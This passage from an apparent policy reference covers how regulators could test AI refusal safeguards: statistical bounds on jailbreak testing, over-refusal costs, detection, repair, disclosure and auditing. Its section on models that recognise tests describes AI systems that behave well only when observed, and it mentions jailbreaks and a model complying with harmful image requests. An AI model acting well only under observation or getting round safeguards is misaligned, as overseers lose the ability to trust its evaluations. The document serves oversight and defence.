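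If none of 3,000 attempts succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.1%. If the public then makes 100,000 attempts of the same kind in a year, about 100 could succeed without contradicting the test. One success in *n* attempts raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to 6.3/*n*. A developer therefore has much to gain from dismissing a single failure as a fluke, or from fixing it and rerunning the same questions until the count is zero.

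The attempts also have to be independent. A tester might produce 3,000 prompts by rewording 20 ideas 150 times each. If all the versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the test amounts to 20 attempts, and the upper bound is about 14% instead of 0.1%. Regulators should ask how many different methods the testers tried, and be wary of relying on a large number of prompts.

### Attackers who adapt

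Attackers search for whatever the test missed, so the bound on the failure rate doesn't apply to them, even when the test attempts are independent. Suppose one wording in 100,000 gets past the model's refusals. A test of 3,000 randomly chosen wordings would miss it about 97% of the time, and the developer would report a perfect score. A criminal who found that wording could use it repeatedly and share it with others.

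Counting hours of skilled searching is more informative. If testers find no bypass in 1,500 hours, and bypasses turn up at a constant rate, the same arithmetic gives an upper bound of 3/1,500, or one every 500 hours. If 10,000 members of the public each spent an hour searching after release, that rate would produce 20 discoveries. To be 95% confident that the public had less than a 5% chance of finding even one bypass, testers would need to search for nearly 600,000 hours without success, or roughly 300 years of full-time work.

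This calculation is too pessimistic in treating a casual user as equal to an expert, and too optimistic in assuming that attack methods never improve. Automated tools easily add hours of testing, but mainly for the kinds of attack their designers thought of.

Clymer and colleagues continue the tests after release, and their testers also look for jailbreaks on social media and black markets, as an attacker would. This gives the developer a current estimate of the risk, but it only helps if the developer can act on an increase in risk before somebody does serious harm. When a single successful attempt could cause a catastrophe, passing a test before release is weak support for making a product public.

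### Models that recognise tests

*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) explains a limit on what any behavioural test can show by comparing models to drivers who slow down for a speed camera and speed up after it. A model that always follows a rule and one that follows it only where somebody would notice a violation get the same score whenever somebody is checking. Disguising the test doesn't solve the problem, because a model that behaves well may have recognised the test anyway.

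Baum and colleagues write about AI agents, which often act unobserved and may break a rule to complete a task. The argument applies less naturally to refusals, since a chatbot has no obvious reason to help a stranger make a weapon. But developers also train models to complete users' tasks, so a request that looks like real work might get more help than one that looks like an exam question. The argument shows only that a high refusal score can't rule out this behavior, not that any given model behaves this way.

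The example safety case depends on the model behaving the same way in tests and in use. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues supported that premise partly by arguing that language models didn't appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. The premise now needs new evidence, because Anthropic warned in August 2026 that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

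Test results can also mislead if the public version has different settings, or if its use involves tools or long documents that the testers never used. Regulators can reduce these differences by running unannounced tests on the public product from ordinary accounts. They can also have reviewers read a random sample of real conversations, including ones that no monitor flagged. This shows how people actually use the model, but it intrudes on their privacy, and the sample may contain nothing relevant. If one conversation in a million includes a dangerous request, a sample of 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing one. Reviewers would have to concentrate on subjects such as virology and exploit writing, and they could still miss a well-disguised request.

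### What an attacker gains from a bypass

A jailbreak matters much less if the model's answers add little to what the attacker could already get. To measure how much they add, testers can give the same tasks to the jailbroken model and the unprotected one, then compare both with tools that the regulator has no power to restrict. For biology, a controlled study might give one group the jailbroken model and another group ordinary tools, and ask both groups to attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task.

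A developer can make such a study look reassuring by keeping it small. Suppose 2 of 20 people succeed with ordinary tools and 5 of 20 succeed with the model. The second group succeeded two and a half times as often, but if the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 40% of the time. The developer could truthfully report "no significant difference", but the data are compatible with the model raising the success rate by almost 40 percentage points. A regulator should ask for the largest gain that the study can't rule out.

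Results from beginners may not apply to skilled users, who could get more from a partly useful answer. Developers can also understate how much a model helps users by testing it with a jailbreak that damages its abilities when a better jailbreak might not. They should therefore always report results for the model without safeguards beside those for the jailbroken model.

### The price in blocked work

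A test of over-refusal shows whether the safeguards achieve their score by blocking legitimate requests. An average over all users hides the burden on a few, so the test should use real tasks from the people most likely to need help with the restricted subject, such as hospital security staff and vaccine researchers.

A developer can lower its over-refusal rate without making the model more useful. If the model gives a vague answer instead of declining, the answer is scored as a success if graders only count refusals. The same may happen when a weaker model answers in place of the one the customer chose. Graders should therefore judge whether the user could complete the task.

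A high over-refusal rate shows that legitimate users need another means of access and that the developer may soon feel commercial pressure to loosen the filters. It doesn't show that the safeguards are unsafe, and a regulator may well accept it for catastrophic risks.

### Detection, repair and retesting

If testers can't rule out a jailbreak, it matters how long one stays useful. Regulators can measure detection by having testers stage misuse from planted accounts without the monitoring staff knowing. If monitoring catches 30 of 40 accounts, the detection rate is about 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 59% to 87%. These tests provide some of the only available evidence on how much misuse a company misses. Real criminals may be more careful than the testers, so the true rate could be lower.

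The hypothetical developer in the example safety case updates its model and filters every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold *T*, the developer has one month to reduce it, by restricting access if nothing else works. When Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak using example settings, risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices needed a long time to complete an attack.

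Taking a month to repair a safeguard would be far too slow when an exploit can shut down a hospital in an afternoon. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast attacks as an open problem. Quick repair does little to protect against them, so the regulator has to rely on preventing the first successful attack.

Developers can also make their repair times look shorter by starting the clock when staff confirm a jailbreak rather than when someone reports it, or by counting it as fixed once they block the reported prompt, even if close variations still work. Repair time should run from the first report until an independent tester can no longer reproduce the problem or its obvious variations.

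Regulators should require a new test after every significant change to the model, its filters or its tools, since refusals can get worse between versions. The AI Security Institute notes that users may also get more from an unchanged model if outsiders develop new agent software or new ways around safeguards. A developer can avoid retesting by calling each update minor. Testing on a fixed schedule limits that option, and a short standard test after every update would show when a full one is necessary.

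### Reports from outsiders

Anyone who finds a dangerous jailbreak needs a safe way to report it. In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete process for doing so. For jailbreaks involving biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, both companies required researchers to join a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement that still applied after the company fixed the jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, excluded jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they had.

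In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, with redacted evidence that the model had given guidance on building a chemical weapon. SpaceXAI sent only an automated reply. A company may have a legal reason to ignore such reports, because a record that it knew about a danger could help victims prove negligence. Lawmakers could counter this by penalising companies that fail to acknowledge reports and giving some protection to those that fix the problem promptly.

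Anthropic's newer channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 shows that developers can take reports without requiring secrecy. Anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse, modelled on a centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988, to handle jailbreak reports for the whole industry. It would grade reports, alert every affected company and the government, and publish how often jailbreaks occurred and how long fixes took.

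A low number of reports may mean that safeguards are good or that the reporting form is hard to find. Published figures should include rejected and unanswered reports. Otherwise, a company could improve its record by ignoring reports.

Reports of actual misuse are stronger evidence that a safeguard failed, but they arrive too late to prevent the harm. Scott Singer and colleagues say in *Trust but Verify*, their November 2026 report on California's law, that the state must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They treat sorting incident reports by urgency as one of the main choices in carrying out the law. For a misuse case, officials would need to know at least which safeguards the user got past, how long the user had access and what the model provided.

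### Who does the checking

In a White House accord of September 29, 2026, major AI companies agreed to have outsiders assess their safety controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls, agree to examine only part of them and then issue a favourable report. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but is right about these omissions.

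ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warned that, without a strong requirement for outside verification, California might enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws that set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). A registry makes auditors easier to find and, if the state removes bad ones, easier to discipline, but developers can still choose the most lenient auditor listed.

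*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments license private regulators. The government would set the required outcomes, and developers would have to buy oversight from a licensed firm. Competition between these firms might produce better testing methods than a government office could. But the government would need to check that each regulator was achieving the outcomes, which would be difficult because successful misuse is hard to count. Hadfield had ties to OpenAI, and Clark to Anthropic.

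The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Under Executive Order 14409, which the paper addresses, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes separating those jobs and leaving the final decision with federal agencies. It doesn't cover refusal tests, but the same centres could run them. It also calls for public criteria for choosing trusted partners, which would make access restrictions easier to examine.

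Government testing doesn't always give the public evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to new models before and after release, but provided no public transparency about the tests. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* says the 2026 order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress. Testers have to withhold working jailbreaks, but they can still publish the hours spent, the broad result and whether the developer fixed the fault.

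### A proposed standard

The table below is this reference's proposal. Like the Department of Energy's hazard categories, it assigns each of a model's functions to a level regardless of safeguards.

| Harm if safeguards fail | Evidence required | Who checks | What triggers access restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Limited and reversible**, such as help finding a flaw that ordinary scanners already detect | Stated threat; refusal and over-refusal rates on unseen questions; repair times; an open channel for reports | Developer, with unannounced checks by the regulator | The model answers plainly worded forbidden requests and the developer misses the repair deadline |
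| **Serious**, such as working exploits for unknown flaws in hospital software | All of the above, plus a safety case; expert attacks with hours reported; capability gain after a bypass; planted accounts; retests after significant changes | Assessor assigned by the regulator and paid for by the developer; regulator reviews the result | Testers bypass the whole system within a preset number of hours and gain substantial capability, or an attack would be faster than detection and repair |
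| **Catastrophic**, such as help that lets a novice start an epidemic | All of the above, plus tests of identity checks and vetting | Government testers, before release | None needed: identity checks apply to every user, and only vetted users may work on the dangerous subject. If testers bypass the public version and gain substantial capability, only vetted users keep the model until a repair passes a new test |

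At the serious level, the regulator should base the number of hours on the stated threat. A bypass that takes experts two months is tolerable if the likely attackers would give up after a week, but not if they include a foreign intelligence service. The regulator should restrict only the affected function if the developer can separate it from the rest of the model, and should lift the restriction once new tests justify it.

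The catastrophic level requires identity checks because neither the 3/*n* bound nor a long search can show that one success is unlikely enough. The filters should still stay on for vetted users wherever the work allows. Requiring identification from everyone would be a serious loss of privacy, so the government should reserve this level for very few capabilities.

Testers should remove an open-weight model's refusals before evaluating it. If the model then gives substantially more help with serious or catastrophic harm than other tools already provide, its refusals can't justify publishing it.

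Grok complied with plain requests for sexualised images, which under these rules would have triggered a restriction on that function. Amazon's finding about Fable 5 would not have triggered a restriction by itself if weaker models could produce the same results, but officials could have ordered quick tests of the technique on harder flaws.

### What each side would reject

People who would accept any safeguard that passes its tests would object to the compulsory identity checks, because these apply even to developers whose filters have never failed. OpenAI would probably also oppose the binding triggers, because its federal proposal lets government testers recommend changes but not block a release. Anthropic accepts a government power to block releases but would want the criteria written into law.

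Supporters of access restrictions would say that restrictions at the serious level come too late. A public model could write exploits for users until testers found a way to misuse it, and criminals might find one first. These supporters would reverse the burden of proof and start with vetted users, an approach the table reserves for catastrophic harm.

A strict advocate of use-based regulation would drop most testing before release and spend the money on protecting hospitals and screening DNA orders. Narayanan and Kapoor's version allows monitoring and reporting duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would also allow those duties and would cover questions about who can delay a release, but its supporters would dislike sorting individual functions into levels that soon go out of date. Defenders of open weights would object most to testing with refusals removed, because it could prevent some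 models from ever being published. Buytaert would also ask for evidence that blocking publication would meaningfully reduce the danger.

### What it would cost

Expert testing is expensive for a small company. Four testers working full time for six weeks would spend 960 hours. At an assumed $250 an hour, testing one release would cost $240,000, before any repairs or retests. Desai warns that smaller firms will leave gaps across the market if they can't afford assessments.

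Most small developers would have only the lightest duties, because their models can't do much serious harm. A company that builds on a hosted model could reuse the host's evidence unless it changed the safeguards or added powerful tools. A small developer whose model could help start an epidemic should not be exempt, but a public fund could pay for some of its tests.

Secret rules make compliance harder, because a small developer can't prepare for requirements it hasn't seen. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported complaints about the federal framework that officials had worked out with the largest companies. Regulators could publish the methods and pass marks while keeping the test questions secret.

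The regulator's burden looks manageable. Suppose seven companies each release four significant versions a year, and each review occupies five specialists for three weeks. The reviews would take 420 person-weeks a year, or about nine full-time posts. Planted accounts, appeals and investigations would need more staff. A levy on the largest developers could cover the salaries, but the regulator would be competing with those developers to hire the same specialists.
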